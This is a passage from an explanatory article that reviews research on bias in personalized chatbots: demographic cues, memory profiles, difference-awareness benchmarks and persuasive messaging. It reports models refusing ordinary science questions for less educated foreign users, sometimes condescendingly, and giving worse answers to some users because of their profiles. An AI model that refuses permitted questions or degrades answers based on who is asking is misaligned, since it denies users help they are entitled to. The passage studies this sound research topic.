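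The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the answer. Llama recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about job hunting or tight budgets. When two users had discussed different topics, Gemma's salary recommendations for them differed by an average of $1,677 if they belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they didn't. The models also had trouble inferring users' traits. Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, predicted seven traits of each user from 7,481 of the PRISM conversations. On five of those traits, it did no better than always picking the most common group.

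The title of the 2025 paper probably overstates the effect of how people talk. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate writing style from users' statements of their identity, and the newer results suggest that much of the effect comes from what people talk about.

However, younger people in PRISM were more likely to discuss job hunting, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. In causal terms, the topic is a descendant of age and affects the answer, so the 2017 criterion rules out this influence even if the model never guesses anyone's age. For most users the larger problem is a failure of counterfactual invariance, because a chat about a holiday has no bearing on what a job should pay. Neplenbroek and colleagues also told the models not to base their advice on user characteristics, which helped only with political questions. That would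 make sense if the models were mostly responding to the topic rather than to an inferred identity.

### Different cues for the same identity

The results for age show how much the findings can depend on the method. With chat histories as the cue, Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users, while the follow-up, which used different models, found slightly lower ones for younger users. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found that when users stated their age outright, older users got recommendations up to $5,000 higher.

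That study compared six ways of conveying age, gender or race to seven models. Four of these put a name or an explicit statement in either the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, or the user's message. The other two used chat histories, which came either from real people or from a language model. Groups differed significantly in one of 24 combinations of task and attribute with names in the system prompt, in nine with real chat histories, and in 20 with explicit statements in the user's message. At least one other cue produced exactly the same differences as the real chat histories in only two of those nine combinations.

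The answers under different cues were still highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96, but this mostly reflects differences between the questions. A model will recommend a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier, whoever the user is. Differences between user groups are small by comparison, so the answers under two cues can be almost perfectly correlated even if a different group does better under each cue.

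In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how often different cues lead to conflicting conclusions. They sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights to three models, including GPT-5.2, and added dialect to the cues. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave significant racial differences in opposite directions, and the same was true of gender. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, an auditor who used one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group did better.

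This is partly because some cues reveal identity much more than others. The table shows how often two of the models classified the user as Black when the researchers asked them directly.

| Cue that the user is Black | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
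| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The third model, OLMo 2 7B, never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger disparities in its answers than in the other two models' answers. The wording may have affected its answers directly, without any guess about the user's race, a possibility that Jin and colleagues' graph leaves out. The model may also have made a guess that it didn't state, as Gemma seems to have done with the stereotypically Asian interests.

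An audit that uses one cue therefore measures only how a model responds to that cue, not how it treats the whole group. A test based only on names, like OpenAI's, may find little bias in a model that treats dialect speakers differently. A test in which users announce their race may find disparities that few people encounter, because users rarely do this. Averaging results across cues wouldn't solve the problem, since opposite effects would cancel out. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each one, and checking what else each cue changes, such as the reading level of the prompt. How a model treats a group overall depends on how often its members give each cue, which an auditor can learn only from data on real use.

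## User profiles and memory on questions with a right answer

A chatbot with memory often has written notes about its user, so it doesn't need to guess who they are from their spelling or topics. On many questions, those notes should not change the answer. If Kevin gets an unexpected promotion, his most likely feeling doesn't depend on whether the person asking is rich, Muslim or seventy years old. Researchers can therefore put different notes before the same exam question and count how often the chatbot answers incorrectly.

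### How ChatGPT collects notes about its users

A language model retains nothing from one chat to the next. Memory is separate software that stores text about the user and adds some of it to later prompts. In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, the model could call a tool named "bio" during a chat to save a sentence, for example that the user was preparing for a job interview. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and generates a description of the user. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* announces a more capable version of that process. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer.

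Users request few of the memories that ChatGPT saves about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT data that 80 people had obtained under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and donated for research. The data contained 2,050 saved memories, and for 96% of them the user's message included no request to remember anything. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways, but probably too few to change the overall finding. All of these memories came from the older "bio" tool. The background process is designed to work without requests.

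Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the memories. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. Of the participants, 54% had at least one memory with specially protected data. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. OpenAI's stated policy was to save sensitive details only on request. About half of the memories (52%) recorded something psychological, usually a wish or a plan, but sometimes a fear of failure or a feeling of loneliness. Most of the memories were faithful to what the user had written, though a request for bands like Nirvana became a note that the user likes Nirvana.

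The software then puts the whole profile or a few retrieved sentences into the prompt. The model processes this text together with the question, so a note about the user's religion can affect an answer about chemistry. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response. But choosing the right context is hard. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that language models widely misuse irrelevant memories, for example by recommending fast music that conflicts with what the user needs at the time.

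### One test, two versions of each user

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. Each of its 42 questions describes a situation and asks about the emotions of someone in it. One question is about Kevin's promotion, and the right answer is joy, rather than pride, relief, hope or guilt. Because the questions are about strangers, the user's life should be irrelevant. To check this, annotators judged whether two people from different backgrounds, both trying to be correct, would answer differently. The researchers dropped the nine questions for which at least a fifth of the judgments were "yes".

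They then took 30 profiles from a public collection and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. In one pair, the advantaged user is a white male historian with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and a private library of first editions. The disadvantaged user is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges, rents a moldy basement and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. They put each profile in the system prompt.

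Both kinds of profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models. Ten of the 11 got worse, and only GPT-OSS 20B improved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
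| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Fang and colleagues also measured the flip rate, the share of answers that differ from the model's answer without a profile. It includes changes the score misses, such as one wrong answer replacing another, or gains and losses that cancel out. The flip rate can't be smaller than the change in the score, so Llama 3.2 90B must have changed at least 22% of its answers when the user was disadvantaged. Disadvantaged profiles generally caused more flips than advantaged ones.

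The drop from the first column to the other two is weak evidence of bias, because almost any extra text might have caused it. When the researchers put unrelated conversations before the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44%, a much larger loss than any profile caused. GPT-OSS 20B, which had improved with profiles, fell from 64% to 44%. Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty with paraphrases in medical questions.

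Comparing advantaged with disadvantaged profiles avoids most of this problem, since both add similar text. Six models did significantly better for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 points, but with 33 questions, 5 points is fewer than two questions. The largest gap, 7 points for Qwen2.5 7B, favored disadvantaged users. The experiment clearly shows that an irrelevant profile can change a model's answer. The evidence that the change usually favors advantaged users is weaker, though the stronger models tended to favor them.

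Screening the questions also affected the results. The paper's appendix gives a second set of scores, which appear to come from the full test because the scores without a profile are all multiples of 1/42. On that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8 points higher for advantaged users, compared with 1.3 points higher on the 33 screened questions. Most of its gap therefore seems to come from questions where a person's background might reasonably affect the answer. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, the gap was still about 5 points after screening.

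The appendix also compares ways of supplying the profile. When the software retrieved only the three most relevant sentences for each question, Llama 4 Maverick's gap fell from 6.7 points to 3.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 4.8 to 4.0. This method can't leave out every irrelevant fact, because it always retrieves three sentences, even for a question about Kevin, to which no fact about the user is relevant.

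The paired profiles differ in wealth, job and family as well as race and gender, so comparing them can't show which trait matters. A second experiment used 81 short profiles, one for every combination of three age groups, three genders, three religions and three races. Mistral Large was 6 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones. It was 3 points more accurate for users over 65 than for middle-aged users, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points less accurate for the older group. No single group got the least accurate answers from every model. Fang and colleagues also varied income, education and disability one at a time in three models, and found no significant gaps.

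The reasoning that some models write out hints at why they make errors. Two language models classified DeepSeek-R1's errors, and human annotators settled disagreements. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had used the profile in 71% of its errors with disadvantaged users and 93% with advantaged ones. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figure was below 4% for both groups. A model that considers the user's career when deciding how Kevin feels is treating a question about Kevin as if it were about the user.

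### Wrong answers and refusals for less educated users

School science questions leave very little room for argument about the right answer, less than questions about emotions do. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, with a short biography before each question. The paper was published at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2026, but all three models are now obsolete.

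In one experiment, the biographies had nearly identical wording and the same hobbies, and differed only in education and country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
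| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 2.4 points lower when an American user had less education and 25.5 points lower when an Iranian user did, so testing education only on Americans would have missed most of the problem. GPT-4 was nearly invariant here, although it lost two or three points with another set of less educated biographies. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Its losses look more like the general distraction in Fang and colleagues' experiment than a bias against people with little schooling.

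Other biographies also varied the user's English. "Alexei", for instance, comes from a small Russian village, fishes, repairs an old car and writes in broken English. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography.

Part of Claude's loss came from refusals, which counted as failures. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. It refused to tell a less educated foreign user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered correctly for everyone else. It told another user that a technical question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending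 or mocking.

They suggest two causes in training but didn't test either. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, and training may also teach a model to withhold an answer from someone who might be misled by it. They also acknowledge that the generated biographies exaggerate stereotypes, and that people rarely introduce themselves before an exam question. But memory can put a description of the user before every question without the user retyping it.

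Education and fluency in English are not usually protected attributes, so some of these failures violate counterfactual invariance rather than counterfactual fairness in the narrow sense. But both traits depend partly on where a person was born, and Claude's results also varied with the user's country itself.

These cases are clear because the user gains nothing from the difference. The correct answer to a science question is the same for everyone, so treating users equally doesn't make the answers less accurate, whereas a film site that ignores the influence of gender on taste makes worse predictions. If a model answered every user as well as it answers the users it now serves best, nobody's answers would get worse.

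### Political views in memory and custom instructions

A profile can also reveal political views. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, four statements about guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. The statements were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters but never named a party. They supplied the statements through either memory or custom instructions, then asked eight questions on other subjects.

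The researchers could easily type the statements into custom instructions, but repeating them up to ten times did not get them into memory. They had to discuss each subject with ChatGPT until it saved a memory. ChatGPT saved the Democratic user's support for diversity programs after one message. It responded to the Republican user's opposition with counterarguments for 20 messages, and saved the view only after the user explicitly told it to. The difference could be chance, since there was only one account for each party, but it shows that two users who state their views equally often may end up with one profile more complete than the other.

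The answers differed in ways that fit the users' politics. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended church programs and secure borders with the Republican instructions, and renewable energy and education for girls with the Democratic ones. They found no consistent difference between memory and custom instructions.

Their numerical measure is less convincing. It divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. Answers to Republican and Democratic users scored 0.24 on average, with either memory or custom instructions. But answers to Republican users with memory scored only 0.23 against those with custom instructions, so they were no more alike than answers to opposing users. Without repeated answers from the same account, nobody can tell how much of the difference between answers is chance.

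The researchers deliberately avoided questions with one right answer, so these results are harder to judge than a wrong answer in science. A conservative who asks how to improve the world may want conservative suggestions. The answers about voter registration in America are more troubling. Every version said that registration was necessary, but only the Democratic and neutral versions mentioned problems with the current system, even though any such problems would exist for Republicans too. By contrast, the explanations of how climate change affects the world were nearly the same for everyone.

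A user's stated opinion about a question can lower a model's accuracy much more than a user profile can. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested models on exam questions in philosophy and law. When the user gave an opinion, average accuracy fell by 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. When the model was also personalized, it fell by 15 and 16. However, *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that personalized models sometimes give factual answers that match the user's history instead of the truth. The two results are compatible if a memory lowers accuracy most when it points toward a particular wrong answer, as a record of the user's mistaken beliefs would.

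### Simpler wording and worse answers

None of this means that a beginner and an expert should get the same paragraph. Someone new to chemistry may want short sentences and an everyday comparison, and an answer full of technical terms could be useless to them even if it is correct. One can split an answer into its content $C$, meaning what it tells the user is true or advisable, and its wording $W$. For a question $q$ whose right answer doesn't depend on the user, the requirement is then

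$$P(C_a = c \mid q) = P(C_{a'} = c \mid q)$$

for every content $c$ and any two profiles $a$ and $a'$, with no condition on $W$. This is counterfactual invariance for one part of the output. It would allow a plain explanation for a beginner, but not Claude's extra wrong answers and refusals.

In practice, the two parts are hard to separate, because simplifying usually means leaving something out. For example, "You can look at a total solar eclipse without eye protection" is simpler than the full advice, but it omits that this is safe only while the moon completely covers the sun. A reader who doesn't know that could lose their eyesight. Omitting the history of eclipse glasses also changes the content, but harmlessly. So an evaluator has to check whether the shorter answer would lead the reader to believe or do something that the full answer would not.

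Free choice of wording also needs a limit. Claude correctly told Alexei that the answer to one question was a bar graph, but it did so in insulting imitation broken English, with a "da?" added to one sentence. Alexei's biography mentions his lack of schooling and imperfect English, but it contains no request for help with either. Simplifying the wording is much easier to defend when a user has written "explain this without jargon" in their custom instructions than when the model infers that preference from a biography.

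Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest that chatbots shouldn't personalize answers when users ask for information. For example, health advice shouldn't vary by gender unless the disease differs by gender. That rule makes sense for Kevin's promotion, but it is too broad to apply to every request for information. In OpenAI's example of useful memory, a photographer asks what equipment they need for underwater flash, and ChatGPT uses the stored camera model to recommend a compatible part. The camera model belongs in the prompt because the correct answer depends on it.

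Fang and colleagues tried to train small models to make this distinction. They attached irrelevant profiles to general questions, built about 500 pairs of answers, and trained the models to prefer the correct answer that the profile had not influenced. Before training, Gemma 2 2B scored 5.5 points higher for privileged users; afterward, it scored 2.3 points lower for them. Its overall score on the emotion test rose from 53% to 64%, but its score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, and a second model had a smaller drop in instruction following. All the training profiles were irrelevant, so the training data included no examples of when a profile should matter.

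Users can also turn personalization off. In ChatGPT's temporary chats, an unpersonalized setting keeps memories and custom instructions out of the conversation. But people have to suspect a problem before they use it, and someone who gets a wrong answer about science because of their profile doesn't see the answer they would have gotten without it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the users who got the worst answers may also be the least able to recognize them as wrong.

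## Questions where equal answers are wrong

How Kevin feels about his promotion doesn't depend on who asks, but the correct answer to "Could the US government draft me?" does, because the draft applies to men and not to women. A chatbot that answers "yes" to everyone would pass a test of counterfactual invariance but give women the wrong answer.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a benchmark from questions where group membership changes the right answer. It tests difference awareness, which is a model's ability to treat groups differently where facts, law or context call for it. Garg and colleagues had tried to keep such cases, which they called asymmetric counterfactuals, out of their toxicity training. Wang and colleagues found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models reward a model for ignoring group differences. Chatbots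 also ignored differences that mattered. In January 2025, the researchers asked Google's Gemini for actors to play the last emperor of China, without relying on stereotypes, and it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor.

### Facts, values and associations

Wang and colleagues divide fairness benchmarks into three kinds. A descriptive benchmark contains questions with factual answers, like the one about the draft. A normative benchmark contains questions whose answers depend on a value, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume contest. A correlation benchmark measures associations, for example by comparing the jobs a model names after "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

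"Fairness through Difference Awareness" includes no correlation benchmark, because such prompts don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. For example, a comparison of sentiment in texts about bakers and accountants leaves this open. Failures on the factual and value-based benchmarks also need different remedies, since better sources can correct a factual error but can't settle a disagreement about affirmative action.

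The benchmark has eight scenarios, four descriptive and four normative. Each scenario has 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't, for a total of 16,000.

| Scenario | What the questions ask | When the groups count as different |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which of two countries had a higher share of one religion | The shares differ by more than 5 points |
| Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a US job | It exceeds its share of the workforce by more than 10% |
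| Law | Whom US law allows an organization to treat differently | Legislation or case law permits it |
| Asylum | Which religious group in a country has the better case for US asylum | The government severely restricts it in at least two ways |
| Harmful assumptions | Which assumption about a person is more harmful | One fits a stereotype |
| Offensive phrases | Which of two phrases is more harmful | One demeans a marginalized group |
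| Affirmative action | Whether a job needs more people from one group | The job pays well and the group is underrepresented |
| Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid a custom, or get paid to present it | The custom belongs to a less powerful culture |

The total number of questions overstates their variety, because the legal questions where groups differ come from 66 situations, each phrased in about 15 ways. The researchers account for this repetition in their confidence intervals.

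The normative half also measures agreement with particular values. Someone who opposes affirmative action on principle would answer "no effort is needed" every time and score zero on the questions where the groups differ. Wang and colleagues state the value behind each scenario and advise against averaging the eight scores, so a developer who rejects one of the values can leave out that scenario.

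### The two scores

Every question offers two groups and a third option, that there is no relevant difference. On the questions where the groups differ, let $A$ be the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the wrong group and $C$ "no difference". On the other questions, let $D$ and $E$ be the number of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. The scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

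DiffAware is the accuracy on questions where the groups differ. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, is meant to catch models that distinguish groups when they shouldn't. It isn't simply the accuracy on the remaining questions, because $A$ appears in it too. Here are three invented models on a test with ten questions of each type:

| Model | Right group picked when groups differ | Group wrongly picked when they don't | DiffAware | CtxtAware | Overall accuracy |
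|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no difference" | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | undefined | 50% |
| Always picks a group | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Distinguishes some of the time | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 70% |

The model in the top row passes any counterfactual swap test, since replacing "men" with "women" never changes its answer. It also gets half of the questions right, but its DiffAware score is zero because it never identifies a difference between groups. DiffAware isn't enough on its own, because a model can get a perfect score by treating every question as one where groups differ, as the middle row shows.

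### Results, and what debiasing does to them

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B had almost perfect scores of 0.95 or higher on two older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new one. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had higher CtxtAware scores, but their DiffAware scores were no better.

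The researchers then added four debiasing instructions from earlier work to the prompts of three of the larger models. One instruction says it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic, so it's unsurprising that models then answered "no difference" more often. Another only asks for an answer that is unbiased and doesn't rely on stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions but also on factual ones. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to saying that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the models took "unbiased" to mean granting asylum to somebody.

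Instructions that encourage difference awareness raised DiffAware on normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also distinguished between groups they should have treated alike. A general instruction seems to change how often a model distinguishes between groups without making it better at doing so in the right cases.

All ten models are now obsolete, but newer ones still do badly on parts of the benchmark. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5.5, in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*. They tried 22 prompt formats, varying how the answer options appeared and whether the model had to explain its answer before or after giving it. GPT-5.5's DiffAware ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 on occupations and from 0.75 to 0.79 on law, but only from 0.14 to 0.40 on harmful assumptions.

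Format explained 90% of the variance in DiffAware for the median combination of model and scenario. Within each combination, the only other source of variance was randomness between runs, so this figure mostly shows that format matters much more than chance. The range of scores across formats better shows how large the effect is. GPT-5.5's legal score hardly depends on format, but its score on harmful assumptions can nearly triple, so comparing two models on that scenario means little unless the comparison covers several formats.

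### Do models know more than their answers show?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognize relevant differences but don't use this ability. They suggest that when a model must notice that a group difference is relevant and decide what follows from it at the same time, it uses the simpler rule of treating everyone equally. They call this fairness heuristic substitution and compare it to the psychological finding that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead.

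Their remedy splits the task into two prompts. The first gives the question and two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The liberty principle gives everyone equal basic rights, and the difference principle allows inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. The model has to decide whether group membership is relevant and reply with one word, "liberty" or "difference". The second prompt then tells it to use its own judgment and answer the original question.

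Zhang and colleagues tested this on the four normative scenarios with ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6-Luna. They left out the descriptive scenarios, where a wrong answer might mean only that the model didn't know the fact. Of the five prompting methods they compared, the two-stage method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and scenario. The table shows their results averaged over the ten models, along with overall accuracy, which also counts the questions where groups should be treated alike.

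| Scenario | DiffAware, direct question | DiffAware, two stages | Overall accuracy, direct question | Overall accuracy, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the models identified more real differences but also reported more that didn't exist, so their overall accuracy didn't improve. Wang and colleagues' pro-difference instructions had the same effect. In the first stage, eight of the ten models answered "difference" to more than 96% of the affirmative action questions, nearly matching the hypothetical model that always picks a group, although only half of those questions warranted that answer.

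Accuracy did improve in the other two scenarios, but apparently not because the models identified the relevant differences. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the first-stage replies with the correct labels, and then with the opposite ones. Average accuracy on harmful assumptions was 41% with correct labels and 39% with wrong ones. On offensive phrases, it was 73% and 70%. If identifying the differences had caused the improvement, the wrong labels should have lowered accuracy much more.

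Correct labels did raise average accuracy on affirmative action, from 55% to 77%. So the models could use the right distinction when given it but couldn't draw it themselves, which is close to the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Some models also don't seem to default to equal treatment. In half of the questions about harmful assumptions, two people each draw a reasonable conclusion from what they were told, so the right answer is that neither made a harmful assumption. These questions should be easy for a model that defaults to equal treatment. Yet the published scores imply that four of the ten models, including Llama-3-8B, never gave that answer to a direct question. GPT-5.6-Luna fits the hypothesis much better. It got about 97% of these questions right but picked the right group in only 17% of the questions where the groups differed.

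In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they asked Llama-3-8B directly whether a question required recognizing group differences. It answered "yes" 88.6% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only 50.2% of the questions. After they trained it on explanations written by a stronger model, and then on safer versions of the harmful ones, its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. All of the gain came from questions where groups should be treated alike or answers that had previously been unusable. Accuracy on questions where groups differ stayed at about 65%.

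Zhang and colleagues also studied the neurons in seven open models. They identified the ones that reacted most strongly when they switched the first-stage label between "liberty" and "difference". Turning off 100 such neurons in each layer lowered the relevant score by 14 to 20 points on average, compared with at most 1.4 points for random neurons. When the models answered directly, the "liberty" neurons were usually more active than the "difference" neurons. This happened on 1,963 of 2,000 questions in Llama-3.1-8B. But that model, answering directly, picked a group in about 60% of the affirmative action questions, so the imbalance doesn't reliably predict its answers. The neurons may partly encode the word in the prompt rather than a principle of fairness.

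The experiment therefore shows that many models will distinguish groups more often if a prompt raises the possibility, but it is weak evidence that they can identify the cases that call for it. It also limited each answer to a single token, so the models could not write out any reasoning. A model that can reason at length might separate the two steps without help.

### Who should decide which differences count

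Wang and colleagues chose the values behind their normative questions themselves. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no such choice can work for a general-purpose model as a whole. Their argument covers several fairness criteria:

- Unawareness requires removing protected attributes from the data, but text is full of them. In their example, Alice grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy time in South America. Without "Portugal", a reader can no longer tell that she probably went to Brazil.
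- Group criteria such as demographic parity depend on the population. A lender can check its own applicants, but a chatbot has no single population, and a 2021 proof shows that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might serve.
- Counterfactual fairness would require a causal model for every task that a chatbot's users bring.

The relevant attributes also change from task to task. A lender may want to exclude gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex, and someone editing an email about sexism at work needs a model that can interpret references to gender. Removing gender from the model for the lender would make it worse for the other two. A system may also be unfair as a whole even if each of its parts is fair.

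Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop the argument mathematically, and "impossibility" is too strong a word for it. They make a good case that no fixed criterion can be right for every use, but that doesn't rule out a model that recognizes which standard applies to each request. They suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to do this. Until then, they want people to judge fairness one context at a time, and they want developers to involve the affected users and communities and share data on how people use their systems.

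*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, which shares two authors with the difference awareness benchmark, also does not prescribe fair outcomes. Its example is a model trained never to produce racist language, which might be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. The paper instead assigns duties to two kinds of company. Providers, which make models available to others, should study how their training decisions affect fairness and disclose who builds on their models. Deployers, which put models into products, should disclose what people use the products for, along with information about users and personalization. They should also test the products before and after release, on real and artificial data, with outsiders as well as their own staff.

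Under this proposal, companies supply the evidence, and researchers, regulators and the public can then debate which differences are acceptable. Disclosure about personalization seems especially useful, because an outsider who sees two users get different answers can't otherwise tell whether the system used something the users had told it or guessed from their names. The public would learn what kind of personalization a product uses, and each user could see the details about themselves. But collecting data on users' identities can endanger some of them, such as noncitizens and queer people, so the proposal calls for strict limits on who can see that data. It also leaves open the hardest step, deciding which differences are acceptable. If a company disclosed that its chatbot gives women different career advice, people would still disagree about whether that was wrong.

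### From groups to individual users

A high DiffAware score doesn't show that a model will treat its users well, because the benchmark's questions are about groups rather than the person asking. Some group differences apply to every member, as the draft law does, but most are averages. If Black Americans are underrepresented among management analysts, a model can use that fact to answer a question about hiring policy, but not to tell whether a particular Black user wants to be a management analyst. A model that applied its knowledge of groups to individuals could score well on the benchmark while constantly stereotyping its users.

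Wang and colleagues list other limits. Multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does when it writes a letter or gives advice. Four of the eight scenarios explicitly concern the United States, and the legal one reflects the law at the end of 2024. The scores also combine race, gender, religion and other attributes, so a model could handle one well and another badly without the scores showing it.

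Pan and colleagues use 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, which are somewhat closer to real use. Their training raised the share of answers that treated group differences appropriately from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. Tang and colleagues have two copies of a model discuss a question and measure how often each gives way to the other. Some models gave way less often when the prompt assigned them a Black, older or female identity than a White, young or male one. But the prompt assigns the identity to the model, not the user, so the results don't show how the model would treat a Black or older user. Testing that would require sending the same request under different user profiles and judging whether the answers in each pair should differ, as in the labeled pairs that Demir and colleagues use for training.

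Difference awareness and fairness toward the user also conflict less than they first appear to in the military draft example. A chatbot can tell every user that the government can draft men but not women. This recognizes the difference between the groups while giving everyone the same answer, and the chatbot doesn't have to guess the user's sex from a name. The same approach doesn't work when the user needs an answer specific to them, such as whether their blood test result is normal when the normal range differs by sex. The chatbot then has to know the user's sex, and asking is safer than inferring it.

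## Persuasive messages tailored to age and gender

A health campaign that asks a language model for a message to women over 65 wants the model to take the readers' age and gender into account. Writing the same text for everyone would be counterfactually fair, but it isn't what the campaign asked for. The campaign might still object if the model gave men firm arguments and women warm ones. In *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, Tunazzina Islam (2026) measured both how differently a model addresses each group and how well its messages fit them. The attribute that changes here is the reader's, not that of the chatbot's user or someone the text describes.

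### Firm with men, warm with women

Islam had already found such differences in an audit published five months earlier, *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026). GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote 1,320 short messages in favor of either fossil fuels or clean energy, for men and women in four age groups. To measure how hard a message pushes its reader, the audit introduced the Persuasion Bias Index:

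$$\text{PBI} = \frac{H - L}{H + L} + \frac{C - D}{C + D} + 0.1\,N$$

$H$ and $L$ are the numbers of high-agency and low-agency verbs, as rated in a published word list. $C$ counts words of certainty such as "must", $D$ counts hedges such as "might", and $N$ counts commands. A message with two high-agency verbs, no low-agency verbs, one word of certainty ("will"), one hedge ("might") and three commands scores $1 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.3$.

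GPT-4o's messages averaged 0.56 for men and 0.33 for women, and Llama's averaged 0.12 and −0.01. Mistral's overall difference was small enough to be due to chance, but all three models used more certain language with men. In a smaller test of age, words about warmth were heavily overrepresented in messages to people over 65, though each model wrote only four messages per age group.

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, found much the same pattern in 13 models, including GPT-5. For example, they asked for a message persuading a "female coworker" or a "male coworker" to swap lunch shifts, and had GPT-4o compare the results on 19 features. Messages to women were more affectionate, polite and focused on the relationship, while messages to men were more direct and assertive. Human annotators noticed the same difference in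 one model's texts. Replacing the gendered words in those texts with neutral ones hardly changed GPT-4o's ratings, so the ratings weren't based just on words like "sister" and "bro".

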